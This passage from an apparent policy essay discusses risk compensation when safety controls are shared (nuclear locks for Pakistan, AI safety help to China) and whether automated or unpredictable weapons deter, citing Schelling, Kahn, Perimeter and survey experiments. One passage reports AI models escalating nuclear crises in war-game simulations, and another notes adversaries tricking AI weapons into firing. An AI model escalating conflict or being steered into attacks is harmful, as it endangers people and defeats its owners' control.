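
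Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some risk compensation but had relied on aggregate data. National totals can't show whether the drivers who got safer cars were the ones who became more reckless.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimated that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 seem to have left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Racing drivers have more reason than commuters to trade safety for speed, because they are competing. Armed forces facing a rival are probably closer to racing drivers. They also resemble Peltzman's motorists in that other people bear much of the added risk. If a navy sends out more patrol vessels, some of that risk falls on foreign crews.

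### How much boldness cancels the gain

Let $r$ be the yearly chance that one weapon at high readiness does serious unintended harm, and $n$ the number of weapons kept at high readiness. When the chances are small, the total risk is about $rn$. If a lock cuts $r$ to a quarter and the owner responds by keeping five times as many weapons ready, the total becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,r \times 5n = 1.25\,rn,$$

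which is 25 per cent higher than before. The break-even point is four times as many weapons. In general, if a control leaves a fraction $f$ of the original risk per weapon, the owner can multiply the number of ready weapons by $1/f$ before the total returns to its old level.

A large safety improvement is hard to cancel by keeping more weapons ready. If a lock removed 99 per cent of the risk from each weapon, the owner would have to keep a hundred times as many ready to restore the original risk. But if a control removes only a fifth of the risk, a 25 per cent increase is enough. Only the increase that the control causes counts against it. A rival that was going to expand its fleet anyway is less dangerous if each vessel is more reliable.

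### Pakistan, 1998 to 2003

American officials decided to tell the Soviet Union about the locks after considering the risk that locks would lead to missiles being kept readier to launch. The same worry was one reason the United States decided not to tell Pakistan about them.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India. In October 1999, General Pervez Musharraf overthrew the elected government and took control of the arsenal. His coup showed that Pakistani officers could seize power. Pakistan also had no formal programme for screening the people who handled its nuclear weapons.

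In *Safety, Security, and Stability*, a paper by officers at the US Air Force's staff college, Collins, Durham-Ruiz and colleagues (1995) had already argued that the United States should drop its refusal to give technical help to new nuclear states. They feared that these states would have to relearn the lessons of the Cold War and "may not be so lucky". The measures they listed as useful included coded locks and storing warheads apart from missiles. They did not ask whether a state that got the locks would still store its warheads separately.

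The United States continued to refuse help after the tests. Officials argued that helping would reward Pakistan for testing and suggest to other countries that the United States was not serious about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, India and Pakistan repeatedly asked the established nuclear powers for permissive action links or something similar. Shaun Gregory, a British researcher who had interviewed officials in both countries, doubted that they needed them. In his chapter of *Controlling Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Ollapally, 2001), he argued that they asked largely because they wanted the legitimacy such technology would bring. Both countries could keep control cheaply by requiring two people to act together and by storing warheads apart from missiles until they were needed.

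The attacks of September 11, 2001 changed American priorities. Nuclear security and command had not been a prime concern while Pakistan was building its weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security in Pakistan*. Now the United States was about to fight a war in neighboring Afghanistan, and news spread that retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Denies Talks With Pakistan on Nuclear Security* (2001) reported that Pakistani officials had told the *New York Times* the two governments had discussed protecting the arsenal, and that the Bush administration denied this. Within weeks, Secretary of State Colin Powell said publicly that Musharraf could have any technical help he needed to improve security. On November 11, Powell said he and Musharraf had directly discussed the danger of the weapons falling into the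 wrong hands. The Arms Control Association called his statement the first official acknowledgement of such talks since the attacks.

American officials then had to decide whether the help should include locks. Pakistan was thought to keep its warheads in parts, away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. A thief would have had to find and assemble several pieces, and a rebellious officer would have needed help from other units. Officials feared that if Pakistani commanders got reliable locks, they would feel free to keep complete weapons in the field. They also raised the same Nonproliferation Treaty objection that the United States had earlier used to refuse China.

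Pakistani officers were wary of American locks because they suspected that the devices might contain a hidden off switch that would let Washington disable Pakistan's weapons in a war. The idea wasn't far-fetched, since modern locks can disable a warhead after too many wrong codes. In late 2001, the American press was also reporting that US special forces were training to seize Pakistan's warheads.

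The two governments settled on simpler measures. The United States spent about $100 million over roughly six years on training guards and on equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. The New America Foundation's *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* says the aim was to protect the arsenal against theft or terrorism. Pakistan never let American officials see much of how it used the equipment, so they could not tell how much it had reduced the danger. But better security at a depot does not give a commander a reason to move warheads out of it.

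### Leaving the weapons in pieces

Peter Feaver, the political scientist who distinguished assertive from delegative command, argued that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were safer disassembled than they would be assembled and locked. A weapon in pieces can't be fired, so its owner doesn't have to trust a lock's code, its circuitry or the people who guard the code.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, gave similar advice in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with Kenneth Waltz. He favoured sharing technology that improved safety and security without making forces readier for use. Sharing more than that could be "highly counterproductive" if it persuaded new nuclear states that they could safely run large arsenals on high alert. He thought the United States and Russia should copy the new nuclear states by keeping very small arsenals, with warheads stored apart from missiles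 and under civilian control. By this test, Washington could help Pakistan store and transport its weapons but should avoid any work related to fitting warheads to missiles.

The main reply is that Pakistan would assemble its weapons in a crisis anyway. During the 1999 Kargil fighting with India, Indian officers believed that Pakistan had begun to ready its nuclear forces. Depots are tempting targets, and Gregory, who was otherwise not very worried about the region, expected commanders in a serious conventional war to give up some control for readiness. If so, the weapons would be complete and unlocked during the weeks when a mistake would do the most harm.

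An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose Pakistan has 40 weapons and spends four weeks of the year in crisis. A complete, unlocked weapon carries 1 unit of risk in a calm week and 5 in a crisis week. A lock cuts the risk to a quarter in either kind of week, and disassembled weapons carry no risk.

| | Complete weapons, 48 calm weeks | Complete weapons, 4 crisis weeks | Risk over the year |
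|---|---|---|---|
| No locks, full assembly in a crisis | 0 | 40 | 800 |
| No locks, cautious assembly in a crisis | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Locks, and a bolder posture | 10 | 40 | 320 |

Locks cut the risk by more than half if Pakistan would otherwise assemble 40 unlocked weapons in every crisis, even with ten weapons now kept complete all year. They increase the risk if fear of losing control would otherwise limit Pakistan to ten. The risk is the same with or without locks if the number would otherwise be 16. Feaver's argument is therefore strongest if Pakistan's leaders distrust their officers enough to hold back in a crisis. The alleged preparations of 1999 are evidence against this, but we can't tell from them how many weapons Pakistan would have assembled.

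If Pakistani officials are right that the country's weapons now have coded locks of Pakistani design, refusing to supply locks did not keep Pakistan without them for long. Its nuclear forces also grew, and the New America Foundation estimated that its three plutonium reactors could supply at least a dozen new weapons a year. In one respect, the forces also became readier for battle. In 2011, Pakistan first tested Nasr, a short-range missile that troops would have to move towards the front early in a war. Nobody has shown that the locks contributed to either change. Risk compensation could explain both, but so could fear of India's larger army, and Pakistan presented Nasr as an answer to Indian plans for a rapid invasion.

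### Better brakes for a rival's AI

Karson Elmgren applies the Pakistani worry to China in his RAND commentary. He writes that sharing the "seatbelts and brakes" of AI could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously", because more trustworthy AI is more likely to be used where a failure matters. This could make China a stronger competitor. It could also bring slightly safer but still unreliable systems into military use, where they might start a crisis, and it could lead to civilian accidents large enough to affect other countries. Elmgren concedes that even some of the nontechnical cooperation he prefers could have the same effect, because a good framework for managing risk also gives an organisation confidence to go ahead.

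His phrase "marginally safer" describes the worst case in the arithmetic, where a small fall in $r$ produces a large rise in $n$. This can happen because owners react to how safe they think a system is. A navy whose patrol vessels pass an impressive new test may triple its patrols, even if the test covered only calm traffic and the vessels are hardly any safer in a crowded strait. A test that exposes faults would have the opposite effect, so a state that shares testing methods should prefer ones that are hard to pass.

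Making a rival's weapons safer leads it to deploy them more boldly only if doubts about their safety were holding it back. Suppose a rival will field 500 armed vessels whatever the tests show, and each has a yearly chance of 4 in 1,000 of making a mistaken attack. Help with assurance that cuts this to 1 in 1,000 lowers the expected number of attacks from 2 a year to 0.5. Now suppose a more careful rival has kept most of the same vessels in trials, with only 50 at sea, because it doesn't trust them. It can expect 0.2 attacks a year. If the same help persuades it to send out all 500, the number rises to 0.5. Help therefore reduces the danger most when the rival is reckless, and may increase it when the rival is careful. A careful rival will probably solve the problem itself in time, though, in which case the help only makes the increase come sooner.

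Outsiders could look for several signs of which kind of rival they face. A careful military delays a weapon that does badly in trials, and after an accident it withdraws the weapon until it has found the cause. A jump in patrols or new missions after a safety upgrade, with no change in the threat, would be fairly direct evidence of risk compensation. No one appears to have collected this evidence for military AI.

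The war in Ukraine suggests that armies under attack don't wait for autonomous weapons to become reliable before using them. Because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, Ukrainian units have fitted drones with software that follows a chosen target for the last stretch of the flight. Manufacturers test and revise the software at the front. Units had reason to use it early, since they urgently needed to stop losing drones to jamming, and a guidance failure usually just wastes a drone. Ukraine has been slower to let software choose the targets, partly because it can't reliably tell one side's soldiers from the other's. Distrust still limits that use, and better recognition would probably remove the limit.

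The United States has moved towards putting deployment ahead of testing. In 2023, the Pentagon's Replicator programme set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and it fell well short. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to fewer than 50 people. The government was pressing for more drones while shrinking this office, so it was not treating assurance as a condition of fielding them. But the directive on autonomous weapons still required tests and senior approval, and the missed Replicator deadline is hard to interpret because production problems and doubts about reliability can both cause delay.

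Less is known about China. The army's many requests for AI suggest haste, but warnings in its newspaper against relying on AI suggest that commanders still hold back because they distrust it. If the warnings reflect how Chinese units behave, Elmgren's worry applies more to China than to a country already at war.

Sagan's test also applies to help with AI. Recall systems and accident logs make a vessel safer, but they may also encourage commanders to send it somewhere more dangerous. The closest equivalent to storing warheads disassembled is keeping a vessel's ammunition ashore while it patrols. Locking the firing software until headquarters sends a key would be more convenient, but a commander can undo the lock in seconds, and no satellite will see it. Loading ammunition takes hours in port, where the other side can watch and ask what is happening. If the vessel in the strait had sailed without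 ammunition, its software could still have mistaken the supply ship's turn for an attack, but the vessel could not have fired.

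## Unpredictable weapons as a deterrent

Making weapons safer can weaken their deterrent effect. A patrol vessel that leaves its ammunition ashore can't shoot anyone by mistake, but it also gives other navies little reason to keep their distance. A state may object to better control over loaded weapons for a similar reason, because opponents may stay away if they can't be sure what the weapons will do. A rival that thinks this way will count some loss of control over its own weapons as an advantage.

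### How a risk can deter

The idea goes back to a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* on "the threat that leaves something to chance", where Schelling starts with a weakness in ordinary threats. Suppose a leader threatens nuclear war over a disputed island. War would ruin his own country too, so his opponent can take the island and expect him to back down. Saying that he *might* start a war hardly helps, because the choice is still his and his opponent knows he would rather back down.

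The leader can instead create a danger that he doesn't fully control. Schelling compared this to rocking a rowing boat. Few would believe a passenger who threatened to drown himself and everyone else, but they may do what he wants if he rocks the boat hard enough that it could tip over. Troops near a border can have a similar effect, since a small fight may grow in ways that neither government intends. Schelling thought the 1958 landing of US troops in Lebanon succeeded because it was risky, and because the Communist governments' response could raise or lower the risk.

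The risk can be small. Suppose a challenger stands to gain 10 by seizing the island, and a disastrous war would cost it 1,000. If seizing the island carries a risk $r$ of war, the attempt is worth

$$10(1-r) - 1000\,r,$$

which is negative once $r$ exceeds 10/1,010, or just under 1 per cent. In general, if the disaster costs the challenger $X$ times what it hopes to gain, any risk above $1/(1+X)$ deters it. A leader who would never choose a certain war might accept a 2 per cent risk of one, and here that is twice what he needs.

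### Secret orders, automatic retaliation and erratic weapons

An opponent may be unsure what a weapon will do because its owner keeps the orders secret. A navy, for example, might not reveal how close foreign ships can come before its patrol vessels fire. The navy can keep this ambiguity and still control its vessels, because its own commanders know what they have ordered.

Automatic retaliation works in nearly the opposite way, because the opponent is supposed to know exactly what will happen. In his 1960 Daedalus essay, Herman Kahn described the extreme case, a device buried deep underground that could destroy the earth. A computer would set it off if sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. His Doomsday Machine did well on everything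 except control. If deterrence failed even once, the machine would kill everybody, and no one could stop it. Kahn had raised the idea in military briefings for two years, and almost everyone except a few scientists and engineers had rejected it.

He also considered a machine that would enforce a published list of forbidden Soviet acts. The Soviet Union would rush to build its own, he thought, and each side's list would probably begin by forbidding the other's machine. Even if only one side had a machine, the first disagreement about its list would destroy the world. Automatic retaliation therefore needs a line that nobody can misunderstand or cross by accident. The patrol vessel in the strait had such a line, since it could fire only on craft that attacked it, but its software misjudged whether the supply ship had attacked.

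That misjudgement is an example of behaviour that nobody, including the weapon's owner, can predict. Such behaviour conflicts with controllability more directly than the other two sources of uncertainty do. People who say that "unpredictability deters" often mean secret orders or automatic retaliation, and evidence for either has little bearing on the value of erratic weapons.

### How automatic Perimeter was

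The Soviet system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", is the best-known real attempt at automatic retaliation. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), which drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, describes a test on November 13, 1984. The General Staff sent a radio station near Moscow a message that contained part of the code for unlocking Soviet missiles and enabled the station to order a launch by itself. The station passed the order to a communications rocket at a test site, which relayed it in flight to a missile in Kazakhstan. That missile then launched towards Kamchatka. In a war, such rockets would have launched missiles based across the Soviet Union without any action by the crews at the silos.

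Accounts of Perimeter largely agree that the military leadership had to switch it on, but they differ on what happened once it detected an attack. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) states that the system transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, similarly describes one man with a launch button. Blair instead describes a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest ran automatically. It is fairly well established that people were in the bunker, but much less clear whether they were supposed to use their own judgement, so "semi-automatic" is the safest description.

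Perimeter could hardly have deterred the United States while the Soviet Union kept it secret. *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (The Dish, 2009) quotes the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who found that Soviet officials feared the Americans would disable the system if they knew about it, and that they had built it partly "to deter themselves". Like missiles that can survive an attack, Perimeter may have made a hasty Soviet launch less likely, and this benefit doesn't depend on frightening anyone.

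Even publicity did not make the system fully believable. James Woolsey was director of the CIA when Blair's article appeared in the *New York Times*. When Thompson told him about Perimeter years later, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that", according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Thompson said in 2009 that the system was still in place at a lower level of alert. The system could also make an error, and a RAND analysis treats a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear conflict.

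### Threats that nobody can take back

Schwartz and Horowitz give the most developed argument that automation helps a state make threats. They compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can't swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Handing a launch decision to a computer might have the same effect, because the computer will carry out the threat regardless of the consequences unless someone has programmed it to take them into account.

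They tested this on 800 British citizens in September 2023. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. All participants first read an ambiguous warning that did not mention a nuclear response, then an explicit nuclear threat that left the decision either to Vladimir Putin or to a computer.

After the ambiguous warning, 35 per cent of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it. After an explicit threat, 56 per cent thought so, and support for using missiles or aircraft anyway fell from 54 to 45 per cent. On average, respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher if a computer would decide than if Putin would.

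The researchers later ran a version with 117 members of the British Parliament. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that the members were nine points more likely to favour backing down when the threat was automated, but on average did not find the automated threat more believable. The researchers suggest that the members may instead have been less certain what would happen.

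These results support automatic retaliation as a deterrent more than unpredictability, because the computer in the scenario followed a clear rule and the ambiguous warning worked worst. The researchers also told their subjects that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this, since showing an enemy the software might reveal a weakness. Sterbenz and Trager, in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, explain that a threat can distinguish a determined state from a bluffing one only if a bluffing state would be unwilling to accept the consequences of making it. A bluffing state could easily announce that a computer controls its missiles.

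Other writers have seen some value in removing human hesitation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system of its own, because new weapons leave leaders so little time to react. An essay in War on the Rocks calls automated retaliation "potentially stabilizing", since an enemy sure of a fast and precise response would be less likely to consider a nuclear strike, but also dangerous because of the risk of accidents. Defence in Depth's *AI Arms and Influence* (2019) comes closer to defending unpredictability. It connects AI with Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" and asks whether appearing irrational might sometimes be rational.

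Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, instead expect autonomous weapons to spread, feed an arms race and make crises more likely to escalate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that an adversary may be able to manipulate an AI system. The adversary would have less reason to fear a weapon it could trick into holding its fire, and it might also trick the weapon into firing to make its owner look like the aggressor.

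Simulations offer some evidence for each side. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models played the leaders of rival states. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear actions, so raising the danger usually brought more escalation. But GPT-5.2 was so predictably restrained that other models escalated because they expected no forceful response. Predictability can therefore invite a challenge, at least when the expected response is to do nothing. A leader could correct that by giving firmer orders, without making any weapon less reliable. It is unclear how closely language models resemble heads of government.

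### Risk that rises and risk that stays the same

In Schelling's account, a risk deters because the opponent can reduce it by complying. He gives the example of a driver whose passenger pulls a gun. The driver accelerates until a crash is a real possibility, and will slow down once the passenger throws the gun out of the window. Now suppose the car has brakes that may fail at any speed. The passenger is in just as much danger, but throwing away the gun won't make him any safer, so he may as well keep it.

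The same holds for the island. A risk is *conditional* if it rises when the challenger advances and falls when the challenger retreats, and *unconditional* if it stays the same whatever the challenger does. The table uses the earlier values of 10 for the island and 1,000 for the disaster.

| Defender's weapons | Risk if the challenger holds back | Risk if it advances | Value of holding back | Value of advancing | Challenger's choice |
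|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, and never used | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Advance |
| Conditional risk | 0 | 2% | 0 | −10.2 | Hold back |
| Unconditional risk | 2% | 2% | −20 | −10.2 | Advance |
| Some of each | 1% | 4% | −10 | −30.4 | Hold back |

A constant 2 per cent risk makes the challenger much worse off but doesn't deter it from trying to take the island, because it faces that risk whether or not it tries. The challenger holds back only if trying adds about one percentage point or more to the risk.

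A constant risk may even provoke an attack. If the risk of disaster is 2 per cent a year, the chance of one over ten years is about 18 per cent, and the expected loss is about 183. A challenger that could destroy the weapons at a loss of 100 would be tempted to do so. The cautious government that never wanted the island has the same motive, because it faces the same risk.

A patrol vessel's faults are probably a mixture of the two. If its software sometimes mistakes a nearby ship's movements for an attack, the risk rises as ships approach, and captains who know this will stay away. This is the best case for an erratic weapon as a deterrent. But the risk depends on a ship's distance and movements, not its government's intentions, so a supply ship on a lawful voyage faces the same danger as a warship testing the defences. A challenger can also send uncrewed boats to find out what makes the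 vessel fire.

The risk from one such vessel may also be too small to deter anyone from seizing an island. Suppose the vessel has a 5 per cent chance of firing by mistake on each ship that approaches it, and one shooting in 50 leads to a disastrous war. Each approach then carries a 0.1 per cent risk of war, a tenth of the roughly 1 per cent that deterrence requires. To reach 1 per cent, the vessel would have to fire on half of the ships that approached it.

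A leader who wants to use risk this way therefore needs a lot of control. Schelling's ideal device was a box containing a roulette wheel that would spin once a day and start a war if a certain number came up. The opponent would know the odds, and the box would stop when the opponent complied. The odds that a malfunctioning weapon will start a war are unknown, and its owner may not be able to stop the weapon.

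### Danger to the owner

The owner of an unpredictable weapon is exposed to it for much longer than any challenger is. Schelling compared the problem to a watchdog that sometimes bites innocent passers-by. Suppose the owner, like the challenger, values the island at 10 and would lose 1,000 in a war, and that the challenger would certainly take the island if the weapon weren't there. The weapon is then worth keeping only if its total risk of causing an accidental war is below about 1 per cent. Over 30 years of service, that is about one chance in 3,000 a year, and a weapon that meets this limit is already fairly reliable.

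An unpredictable weapon also makes it harder for a state to promise restraint credibly. Schelling pointed out that a threat of destruction works only if it includes an implied promise not to destroy an opponent who complies. A navy can tell foreign ships that they will be safe if they stay at least 10 miles from an island. If its patrol vessels sometimes attack ships at 15 miles, foreign captains have less reason to trust that promise, and therefore less reason to stay away.

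In experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, members of the British public thought an automated system more likely to launch a weapon by mistake, even if NATO did nothing, but members of Parliament saw no such difference. Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of accidents could make a threat more effective by raising the target's sense of danger. That should work, though, only if the target thinks backing down would reduce the danger.

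### Why a weaker state might accept the cost

A government that expects to lose a war may find unpredictable weapons more attractive. Kahn thought the United States and the Soviet Union would reject a Doomsday Machine because both had too much to lose. He worried more about a country like Germany in 1933, rich and skilled enough to build one and "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". Rendall and colleagues likewise expect automated nuclear decisions to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Schwartz and Horowitz say the same of states that fear an attack on their leadership or rapid defeat by conventional forces.

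Such a government can be rational. Suppose a weak state faces a 20 per cent yearly chance of an invasion that would cause a loss of 1,000 units. An unreliable automated system would cut that chance to 5 per cent but add a 2 per cent chance of an accidental war with a loss of 2,000. The state's expected loss would fall from 200 a year to 90, so it should build the system. The same system would raise the expected loss of a secure state, with only a 0.1 per cent chance of invasion, from 1 to about 40.

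This answers the objection that an unpredictable weapon endangers its owner, but only for an owner already in great danger. It does not make an unconditional risk a better deterrent. Even the weak state would do better with a system that deterred invaders just as well and malfunctioned less. If better control cut the state's yearly chance of an accidental war to 0.2 per cent, its expected loss would fall from 90 to 54.

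But invaders might find the more reliable system less frightening. The weak state would lose by accepting better control if doing so raised the yearly chance of invasion from 5 per cent to more than 8.6 per cent. Its leaders can't measure how much the chance would rise, and a government that fears for its survival will probably not take the risk.

### How a rival may read an offer of help

A rival that relies on seeming hard to control has good reason to refuse help making its weapons more controllable. Adding a recall system would be like returning the steering wheel to a driver who had thrown it away to win a game of chicken. Once outsiders know that a leader can stop his weapons at any time, they can demand that he do so. The same applies to use controls, such as locks that prevent unauthorized launches. Some scholars think that giving junior officers launch authority makes a nuclear threat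 more believable, because one of them might act without orders. A state that wants its enemies to worry about this won't advertise that it has installed good locks.

An offer to help a rival control its military AI may also look hostile. The rival's leaders may ask why an adversary with no plans to attack them cares so much whether their weapons would hold fire. During a crisis, they could easily take the offer as preparation for an attack. Pakistani officers suspected that American locks for their nuclear weapons would contain a hidden off switch. A rival may suspect that even honest help is meant to weaken its deterrent by removing the uncertainty that protects it.

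Few nuclear states seem to have valued loose control highly as a deterrent. China asked the United States for locks for its nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan did so repeatedly, and the Soviet Union installed its own. By July 2026, the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan had all made statements in favour of human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. But the statements were vague, and no major nuclear powers were discussing how to put them into practice.

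Russia's position shows that a state's reasons for rejecting limits on unpredictable weapons can be hard to determine. In 2024, it opposed writing terms such as "predictability" and "reliability" into international agreements on military AI, arguing that international law doesn't define them clearly. That may be its real reason, or it may want to remain free to use unpredictable weapons. In a 2026 statement, Russia promised strict oversight by its highest leaders. That promise would be compatible with a system like Perimeter, since those leaders would be the ones to switch it on.

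A state can ease a rival's fear even if the rival refuses technical help. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear states make their forces better able to survive a first strike, so that these states are less tempted to automate launch. This advice is mainly meant for NATO countries managing their own forces, but it gives a state another reason to want its rival's forces to be hard to destroy.
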